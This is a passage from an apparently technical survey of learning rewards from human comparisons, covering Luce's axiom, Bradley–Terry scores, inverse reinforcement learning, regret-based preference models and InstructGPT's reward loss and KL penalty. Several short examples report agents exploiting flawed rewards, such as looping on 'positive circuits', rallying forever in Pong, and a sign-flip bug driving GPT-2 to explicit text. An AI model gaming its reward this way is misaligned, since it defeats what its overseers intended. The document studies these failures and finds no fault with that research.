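Luce's axiom fails when some options are much more alike than others. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half of its buses blue. The axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay at 1 to 1. Commuters don't care about the colour, so the odds between the two buses are also 1 to 1. The axiom therefore predicts that each option will get a third of the commuters, which means the share who drive will fall from a half to a third. In practice, the drivers would keep driving and the bus passengers would split between the red and blue buses.

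Economists call the property behind this mistake independence from irrelevant alternatives. (The independence axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a different condition, about what two lotteries have in common.) Gérard Debreu raised the objection in 1960, soon after Luce's book, and McFadden illustrates it with a pony and two bicycles. The mistake comes from assuming that the random parts are independent. A commuter who likes the red bus more than average will also like the blue one more than average. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model that allows such correlations. Replacing Luce's curve with Thurstone's would not be enough because, as McFadden explains, any formula that uses only the options' average scores and ignores how similar they are has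 the same weakness.

This can matter in RLHF even though annotators usually compare only two answers at a time, because the model still multiplies odds from one pair to the next. The editor in the earlier example had a sad poem, a corrected version of it, and a funny poem. Suppose 99 readers in 100 choose the corrected poem over the original, and readers divide evenly between the original and the funny poem. The odds multiply to 99 to 1, so the model predicts that 99 per cent will choose the corrected poem over the funny one. But hardly anyone who wanted a funny poem will change her mind because of one word, so the corrected poem would probably get only a little over half of the votes.

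No set of scores can fit all three comparisons, so a reward model trained on them can only approximate them. If developers collect only the first two, the model fits both perfectly, but it gives 4.6 points for correcting a word and none for choosing the kind of poem the reader wanted. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing algorithms can reward responses that go against people's preferences because their models make this assumption. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) identifies differences between people as the assumption's main limitation. The poem example is consistent with this, since readers who all had the same taste would not divide evenly.

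### How consistently, or at what risk?

The scores have a more basic limitation, which remains even when the formula predicts every choice correctly. In the earlier example, a woman's gambles placed a book seven tenths of the way from a mug to a concert ticket. Suppose we also watch her choose between the prizes many times, and she takes the ticket over the book 75 per cent of the time and the book over the mug 75 per cent of the time. Both gaps in score are 1.10, so the Bradley–Terry model places the book halfway between the mug and the ticket.

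Neither figure is wrong. The utility theorem measures the strength of a preference by the risks a person would accept, and the Bradley–Terry model measures it by how consistently she chooses. Both scales are cardinal, but the gaps between scores mean different things. The scales would agree if her choices were equally noisy in every comparison, with the noise measured in the utility units that her gambles reveal. Neither theory gives a reason to believe this psychological claim.

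Thurstone had already questioned a similar claim. Edward Thorndike, who had studied cats in puzzle boxes, also built a scale for handwriting, on the principle that differences which judges notice equally often are equal. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* Thurstone imagined three specimens, A, B and C. Judges agree closely about the quality of A, less about B and least about C, while 71 per cent prefer B to A and 71 per cent prefer C to B. On his scale, however, the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B, because when judges disagree more, it takes a larger difference in quality for the same percentage to prefer the better specimen. He thought the principle was probably safe for lifted weights, which look alike, but hardly for English compositions, which a chatbot's answers resemble much more closely.

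The two measures can differ widely for a perfectly consistent person. If the woman always takes the ticket over the book and the book over the mug, her gambles still put the book at 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, her choices show only that both gaps are very large, and any position for the book between the other two would fit. The method can measure the spacing only if her choices vary, so the more consistent an annotator is, the less her own choices reveal about it.

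The noise in annotators' choices also determines the size of the scores. If tired annotators choose A over B only 60 per cent of the time, the gap between the scores shrinks from 1.10 to 0.41, even though their preference for A is no weaker. With the same KL penalty, training then shifts the language model less towards A.

This matters little to a chess federation that only wants to rank its players. But RLHF averages the scores, so a book placed at 0.5 would score lower than a 60 per cent chance of the ticket, even though the woman would choose the book.

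### The same labels, two best models

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) examines the trade-off between performance on one prompt and performance on another, which arises even when a model's answers are deterministic. Suppose a developer can release one of two models. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better birthday poem.

Suppose the developer is either a hospital or a greetings card company. Both would agree that model 1's medical answer is better and that model 2's poem is better, so they would supply the same labels, but the hospital wants model 1 and the card company wants model 2. An algorithm given only the two candidates and these labels, however many there are, must return the same model to both, and it will be wrong for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that no algorithm can always find the preferred model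 from ordinal comparisons alone. This would be true even if all the annotators agreed, because the result concerns the preference of a single developer.

The theorem does not show how often the wrong model wins, and it assumes the labels contain no noise. A defender of the Bradley–Terry model could argue that noise supplies the missing information, since people choose more consistently when the difference between two answers is large, but Whitfill and Slocum raise two objections. First, nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so both improvements are chosen almost 100 per cent of the time and look equally important. Second, most datasets contain only one label for each pair, so nobody can calculate how often people prefer one answer to the other.

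They also checked whether such trade-offs occur in training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and tracked the loss on 100 test comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum had five labellers go through more than 25,000 pairs of answers from two existing datasets and state the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. This took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing the better one. One of the high values, 6.34, was for a question about data structures where the worse answer was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". One of the low values, 0.13, was for two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family". Whitfill and Slocum then changed DPO so that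 the gap between two answers' scores had to match the stated payment.

Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could compare whole models. In 401 trials, the method with payments selected the model that the labeller preferred, or liked equally, 90.3 per cent of the time, against 83.3 per cent for ordinary DPO. The whole difference comes from the 48 trials in which the methods disagreed, where the method with payments was right 92 per cent of the time and DPO 33 per cent. The result is statistically significant, but they had piloted several designs and expanded one after it gave promising results, which makes a favourable figure more likely.

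They also used the payments to train a full language model, a version of Mistral-7B, which is small by current standards. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the version trained on payments won 5.9 per cent of its comparisons and the DPO version 3.8 per cent. The relative gain is large, but both win rates are low and the figures have no error bars. On held-out pairs, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6 and 51.1 per cent. The version trained on payments did better when Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to pairs with high payments, and worse on pairs where the answers differed mainly in style. This is what one would expect if it had learned to give up small improvements for large ones.

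The payments have weaknesses as a measure of strength of preference. They were hypothetical, and on a small set that several people labelled, the labellers agreed only about 67 per cent of the time. The method also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much money she has, which Bernoulli denied in 1738. Labellers with different incomes may value the same improvement differently, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's payments by their standard deviation to put the labellers on a common scale. This assumes that all labellers care equally strongly overall. For future work, they suggest inferring strength from choices between lotteries, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

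### What a network can learn from similar pairs

A reward model can learn how strongly people prefer one kind of answer to another even if each pair has only one label. It applies what it learns from one comparison to others like it, instead of fitting a separate score to every answer. Suppose annotators choose a complete answer over an incomplete one in 95 per cent of such pairs, and a formal answer over a casual one in 55 per cent. From thousands of comparisons, the network can learn a large gap in score for completeness and a small one for formality. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF relies entirely on this kind of generalisation to learn the strength of preferences.

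Pooling can recover the missing frequencies, but the gaps between scores still reflect how consistently annotators prefer one answer to another, not how much the difference matters. If annotators nearly always reject spelling mistakes and dangerous doses, even a network that generalises perfectly will learn large gaps for both.

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to learn the strength of preferences more explicitly. It sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest using a sign of strength, such as how quickly the annotator answered, then trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to comparisons higher in the list. Since one annotator may be faster than another, the method can sort each person's comparisons separately, and it uses only their order, not the times themselves. When a list contains a single comparison, the training loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

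In simulations where Kaufmann and colleagues knew the true utilities, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. They also tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers with four annotations for each pair. Response times were a poor measure of how strong a preference was, perhaps because the time recorded included annotators explaining their choices. Using annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, and reached the Bradley–Terry model's final accuracy with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues did not train a language model with these reward models, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

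The success of using agreement as a signal supports the view that ordinary training misses information about the strength of preferences. But agreement is itself a measure of consistency, in this case between people. If all four annotators rejected an answer, ResponseRank would put that comparison at the top of its list, whether the answer contained a misspelling or a dangerous dose.

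## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

The poems, prizes and recipes in the earlier examples each needed only one score, but a robot that crosses a room takes hundreds of steps, and reinforcement learning needs a reward for each. Someone who watches two robots cross a room can usually tell which did it better, but not how much reward each step should get. Researchers first tried to infer these rewards from experts' behaviour, and later from people's judgements of the learner's own behaviour.

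### Inferring a reward from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that makes an expert's observed behaviour optimal. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Stuart Russell with introducing the problem in 1998, although Kalman had posed it for linear controllers in 1964. Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward to learn from. They thought a reward often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. For example, a driver's policy has to cover every traffic situation, but a reward for arriving soon without hitting anything might explain most of the driver's behaviour.

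Ng and Russell began by describing all the rewards that make a given policy $\pi$ optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let $V^\pi(s')$ be the value of following the expert's policy from state $s'$ onwards. Lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from Bellman's principle. For every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

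The expert's action must lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies this condition whatever the expert does, just as a cost of zero made every control rule optimal.

An algorithm cannot solve this by learning to recognise agents with no goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent with zero reward may do anything, including exactly what an agent with a real goal would do. An algorithm that always recognised the agent with zero reward would therefore also conclude, wrongly, that the agent with a real goal had none.

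Ng and Russell therefore added a rule that favours, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) avoided having to choose a reward. They described behaviour by features, such as a driver's collisions and minutes spent in each lane, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If a learner's average totals match the expert's on every feature, its average total reward matches too, whatever the weights are. The learner can then perform about as well as the expert even if nobody discovers the expert's reward. Degenerate rewards are still a practical difficulty. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) deals with them partly by picking a reward that gives the demonstrators a much higher score than a policy known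 to be bad.

Excluding the zero reward still leaves many others. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Their cautionary example was a simulated bicycle that received a bonus for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, and so learned to ride in circles. They showed that an extra reward is safe if it has the form

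$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, called a potential. If the potential rises as the bicycle nears the goal, riding away costs as much as riding back earns. Over a whole run all the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves only $-\Phi$ of the starting state (with the potential set to zero where a run ends). No policy can change its starting state, so the best policy stays the same. The trolley's two costs, which counted its error before or after each correction, differed by a term of this kind. An observer who sees only the best behaviour in one environment can't tell a reward from any of its shaped versions.

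### Praise, rankings and learning without numbers

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs an expert who can do the task. Few people can demonstrate how a six-legged robot should walk, but the rest can still react to what it does. TAMER, which Brad Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, uses such reactions. A trainer watches an agent and presses keys to praise or criticise it. The agent learns to predict the trainer's reaction to each action and chooses the action it expects the trainer to like most.

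Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, a TAMER agent doesn't add up the reactions it expects in future. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer already takes future consequences into account. Someone who praises a dog for turning towards its kennel is judging where the turn leads, so the praise is closer to a value than to a reward for one step. Trainers also tend to praise more than they criticise, so an agent that maximises total praise may do best by going round in a circle and never finishing the task. Knox and Stone called these loops positive circuits.

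Other researchers asked people to compare behaviours instead. In 2011 Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had an expert rank a robot's behaviours, and used the rankings to estimate how good new behaviours would be. In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. They assumed that the expert prefers whichever stretch is closer to some target policy, and tested the method with simulated answers.

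Also in 2012, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues described a method that uses no numerical reward. It tries several actions from the same state, follows the current policy to the end after each one, and compares the results. It then learns to rank the actions in each state, adopts the policy that takes the top-ranked action, and repeats. This is Howard's policy iteration with comparisons in place of dollar values. They applied it to a simulated cancer treatment, where a numerical reward would have required someone to assign a number to a patient's death.

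### Two-second clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind returned to a numerical reward and used neural networks to learn it. They had an agent act in a simulator and showed annotators pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each clip one to two seconds long. Annotators could choose either clip, call it a tie, or say that they couldn't tell. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the program discarded the pairs that annotators couldn't judge.

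A network then learned to predict a reward for each step. The annotators compared whole clips rather than single steps, so the method added up the predicted rewards over each clip and used the two totals as the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards. The policy's new behaviour supplied new clips, and the annotators' comparisons of these clips were used to correct the reward network.

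Christiano and colleagues made several changes to this method. They assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, since people sometimes press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious. The predicted agreement for a gap of 4.6 is then 94 per cent instead of 99, and it can't exceed 95 for any gap, so one slip on an easy pair can't distort the scores much. They trained several reward networks on different samples of the data, averaged them, and asked about clips on which the networks disagreed. They shifted and rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, because the comparisons do not determine where zero lies.

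To measure success, the researchers used tasks that already had a reward and hid it from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, though each result with human feedback came from a single run. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons, were mixed. The agent learned something in most of the games, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Q*bert, where short clips are confusing. Each answer took three to five seconds, and the experiments required between half an hour and five hours of human time. Labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

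Human feedback sometimes worked better than the true reward, as in the driving game Enduro. An agent that explores at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it rarely earns anything. The annotators rewarded any progress towards overtaking, in effect shaping the reward. Agents also learned behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from less than an hour of feedback (900 comparisons), although members of the research team gave it themselves.

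The learned reward was reliable only for the kind of behaviour that annotators had recently seen. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

### The missing zero

Suppose an agent can either reach a goal in three steps, for rewards of 0, 0 and 2, which ends the run, or wander for ten steps, at 0 each, until time runs out. Reaching the goal is better, by 2 to 0. If every step's reward is increased by 1, the totals become 5 for reaching the goal and 10 for wandering, so wandering is better.

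| | Original reward | With 1 added to every step |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step clips: goal against wandering | 2 against 0 | 5 against 3 |
| Whole runs: goal against wandering | 2 against 0 | 5 against 10 |

The clips still differ by 2, so under either reward the formula predicts that 88 per cent of people will choose the goal clip. If the two clips in each pair are equally long, no number of comparisons can show which reward is right, even though the second makes wandering the best policy.

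*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any task in which runs can differ in length. In its example, an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. If the reward for each step is raised to +1, the agent does best by avoiding the goal. Comparing three steps with three other steps cannot detect this change, because it adds the same amount to both totals. In the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, the history in which nothing happens fixed the zero of the reward, but an annotator who only compares segments of equal length never compares a segment with that history.

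Setting the average reward to zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't solve this in general. In the grid, where every step earns −1, every step would then earn 0 and the agent would have no reason to go anywhere. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem because they had removed endings from their tasks, and adding a constant to every reward does no harm if every run has the same length. A robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on, and the Atari agents got no signal when a game ended. The researchers gave a different reason for removing endings, which was that an ending can give the agent information about its goal that no annotator provided.

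Another solution is to let the clip continue after the goal. If seven motionless steps follow the three-step run and the developer fixes their reward at 0, both runs last ten steps, and comparing them separates 2 from 0 and 5 from 10. But the developer then has to set the zero, and the annotator has to know what a motionless clip is worth. Christiano and colleagues similarly told their Atari annotators to treat a clip that begins after the player's death as average play, neither good nor bad.

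### Summed reward or regret

The formula for clips assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues think this is usually wrong. Suppose an agent in their grid starts five steps from the goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, but almost anyone would choose the first.

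They propose that people compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. When chance plays no part,

$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\big[\text{reward in the clip}+V^*(\text{end})\big],$$

where $V^*$ is the highest total the agent could still earn from a state. At the start this is −5. After two good steps it is −3, so the regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. After two bad steps it is −7, and the regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. With regret in the Bradley–Terry formula, 98 per cent of people should choose the first clip.

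When outcomes depend on chance, they define an action's regret by its average result, so buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins. Comparisons based on regret can therefore reveal which action is better on average when comparisons of outcomes can't. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. If the prize is 9, the risky action averages −0.5, and if it is 11, it averages 0.5. With either prize, an annotator who always chooses the better outcome ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so her answers don't show which action is better. If she judges by regret, she prefers the safe clip when the prize is 9 and either risky clip, even the losing one, when it is 11. She is then comparing lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Annotators of finished answers don't normally do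 this.

From this, Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from annotators who judge by regret, a learned reward that fits the data has the same best policies as the true one. These comparisons also determine the reward's zero point, because adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which behaviour is best, and therefore the regrets. But they can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, because shaping leaves every regret unchanged.

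*SP3O* (2026) objects that an annotator needs to know the best available behaviour, and the odds, before she can feel regret in this sense. It proposes an intermediate model that requires less of her. The objection is strongest for tasks that people can't do themselves, which are the tasks for which researchers turned from demonstrations to comparisons.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people. Participants guided a delivery van through a ten-by-ten grid, gaining $50 for reaching the destination, losing $50 for hitting a sheep, and paying a small amount for each move. Everyone was taught these amounts, so the researchers knew the true reward behind the answers. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

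They measured each model by its average prediction loss, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave the answers people chose a probability of about 54 and 57 per cent respectively (as a geometric average). The regret model is therefore better, but it still predicts individual choices poorly. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed.

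With small amounts of data, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the summed-reward model, while with larger amounts both always did. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons purely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

The instructions may matter too. Christiano and colleagues told annotators to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only events they saw. An annotator who follows this literally should not mark down a clip of a car speeding towards a wall if the clip ends before the crash. Because of these instructions, their annotators may have fitted the summed-reward model better than the van drivers did.

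### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that methods based on summed reward work so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Regret over a clip is also a sum over steps. Each step contributes the amount by which its action falls short of the best action in that state, and the negative of this shortfall is called the optimal advantage. A network trained to explain regret-based preferences with sums will therefore learn the optimal advantage of each action, even if its designers call it a reward.

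In the catalogue problem, an active customer was worth $42.1 under the best policy, and skipping one catalogue reduced this to $28.9. The advantage of posting a catalogue is therefore 0, and the advantage of skipping one is −13.2. A manager can choose correctly by looking only at the advantage, but not by looking only at this season's reward.

Using the advantage as a reward is also harmless in principle. The best action in every state earns 0 and any other action earns a negative reward, so the best policies stay the same. Knox and colleagues show that this reward is the original reward shaped with the potential $\Phi = V^*$, which Ng, Harada and Russell had recommended because it makes learning particularly easy.

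But a learned advantage contains errors, so the best action in some states may score slightly above 0. If an agent can follow a loop with a positive total, it will do so for ever, as Knox and Stone's agents did on positive circuits. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always try to finish, even when finishing is a bad idea. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding motionless steps after the end of a run moved the best scores closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem.

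They apply the same idea to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward. But if annotators have already considered how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation, the score is an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is correct. The program would be the same in both cases. Knox and Stone made the same argument about praise. Here it depends on what annotators actually consider when they read a reply, which can't be determined from experiments with delivery vans.

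### Training annotators to fit the model

Developers could change how people answer instead of looking for a formula that fits them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the delivery task. They taught every participant the same rewards and changed only how they asked for comparisons.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first showed one group each clip's total reward and another group its regret. They didn't tell participants to use these numbers, but each group's answers moved towards the corresponding model. This could not work in practice, since a developer who could calculate the numbers wouldn't need annotators. They then taught one group to work out total reward and another to work out regret, with ten people in each group. Each group's answers again fitted its model better than an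 untrained group's answers did. But the rewards learned from the group trained on total reward led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the limits on what sums over clips can identify, which remain even when annotators behave as the model assumes.

Training in summed reward carried over to a new game with a spaceship, but training in regret did not. The participants who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because the untrained group's answers already fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted summed reward.

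The easiest method was to change the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first wording produced a small but statistically significant shift towards summed reward, and the second had no significant effect. With nine people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

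Teaching annotators to report totals makes their answers easier to interpret, but it also means the developer has decided what counts as a good clip, much as an engineer decides what to include in a cost function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they are changing how people express their judgements, not what those people value. They could be sure of this in the delivery task because they had supplied the values themselves.

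### What annotators think the agent can do

The regret model also assumes that the agent will behave perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but disastrous for a poor one. An annotator who chooses the cliff road because she overestimates the car's skill may teach the car to drive off the cliff. In their model, the annotator measures each action against the policy she believes the agent will follow, instead of the best possible one.

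They tested the effect of an annotator's mistaken beliefs about the agent in a small simulated grid with cliffs. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and the simulated annotator assumed a rate that could be wrong. When the agent moved at random half the time, an annotator who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, against −8.5 for one who expected no random moves. But when the true rate was 10 per cent, the annotator who expected no random moves did better than the one who knew the rate, with 3.1 against 1.5.

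The researchers then asked people to compare 15 pairs of driving videos. All the driving was legal, but in each pair one car was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis excluded almost half of the 259 participants, mostly for failing quality checks, and used only answers given with extreme confidence.

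Dandekar and colleagues interpret this as a change in beliefs about the car, and participants' written comments about its skills were more negative after the crash. The crash could also have reminded people that driving is dangerous, whoever is at the wheel. Both explanations would produce the same labels, but they should call for different behaviour once the car improves. An annotator who chose the slower option only because she distrusted the car would then want the faster one, while a reward learned from her earlier answers would still favour the slower one.

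## InstructGPT: one score from many annotators

Much of the difficulty in learning a robot's reward came from having to add up rewards over many steps. Researchers at OpenAI avoided most of this difficulty when they applied the method to text, because they gave each finished answer a single score. But they also pooled the judgements of dozens of paid annotators, so one score had to represent all of them, even on matters where people reasonably disagree, such as what makes a summary good.

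### From robots to summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue stories cheerfully or with vivid description, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, an annotator picked the best of four texts. Annotators had earlier rated texts from 1 to 10, but the researchers dropped this partly because two good annotators often differed by a "(noisy) monotonic transform". They put the texts in roughly the same order but spaced the numbers differently, so mostly only the order could be trusted. Ratings also drifted as annotators got used to the model's changing output.

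After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote stories that annotators preferred to the original model's at least 86 per cent of the time. The summarisation model, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. Annotators still preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. Their instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate.

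Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this by working more closely with annotators. The researchers trained the annotators, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and checked their work against the researchers' own judgements. Annotators and researchers then agreed on 77 per cent of a sample of comparisons. In 61 per cent of cases, people preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, to those written by Reddit users. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

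In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. They then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and these rankings trained the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

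### The loss and the zero

For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss that trains the reward model $r$ is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)=\log\big(1+e^{\,r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w)}\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the annotator's actual choice. If the chosen answer scores 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points below, the loss is 2.13. With the two scores the wrong way round, as Lambert and colleagues print them, these values change places. (The loss in Ziegler and colleagues has a sign error of its own, a missing minus in front of the logarithm.)

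Ziegler and colleagues also introduced an error in their code when a change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote natural language, but training now pushed it towards the lowest scores. The researchers had told annotators to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

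Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank four to nine answers at once, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example. Lambert and colleagues criticise RLHF for treating labels as independent draws. Grouping the pairs corrected for dependence between labels from the same prompt, but not for any effect of long labelling sessions on the contractors' judgements.

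The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the developers had to choose where to put zero. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores so that the starting model's texts had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Stiennon and colleagues gave the human-written summaries an average of 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' model answers. When every answer gets exactly one score from the reward model, shifting the scores can't change which policy is best. But Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with a fixed −1 for any story continuation without a full stop in the right place. This was one standard deviation below the starting model's average, but without the adjustment it might have been a severe punishment or a generous reward.

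All three projects used a discount factor of 1. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the reward model scores the answer only after the last one. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the score of a 200-token answer would count for only 13 per cent of its value at the first token. Discounting would therefore favour shorter answers when the score is positive and longer answers when it is negative.

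### What the penalty's weight does

Reinforcement learning does not maximise the reward model's score alone. The full reward is

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the model it started as, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If the trained model has become ten times as likely to write some answer, that answer costs it $\beta\ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the model's own answers, the charge is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models.

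Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the model from always writing the same kind of answer, and it keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model learned to score. In the story tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, annotators judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

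The best policy under this reward has an exact formula. For a given prompt, let

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for $r(y)$ and putting it back into the average reward gives

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

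In this formula, the effect of a gap in score depends on $\beta$. Suppose the starting model gives answers P and Q equally often, and 60 per cent of annotators choose P. The Bradley–Terry model then scores P higher than Q by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41 points. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives P 60 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives P 98 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.02$, the weight that Ouyang and colleagues used, the odds of P over Q are more than 600 million to one. Doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. A developer has to choose $\beta$, because the annotators' choices don't determine it, just as nothing about the trolley determined $q/r$.

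Ziegler and colleagues sometimes set a target for the KL divergence between the two language models instead of fixing the weight $\beta$. A controller compared the current divergence with the target and raised or lowered $\beta$ by up to 2 per cent at a time. It worked like the thermostat, with the divergence in place of the temperature.

The formula for $\pi^*$ gives an explicit optimum, as the Riccati equation does, but here the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach it. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable result and found that the trained model was still significantly below it after two million training samples. Longer training largely closed the gap. For larger divergences, the estimate was impractical. InstructGPT's training presumably also stopped well before reaching odds of 600 million to one.

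### Forty contractors

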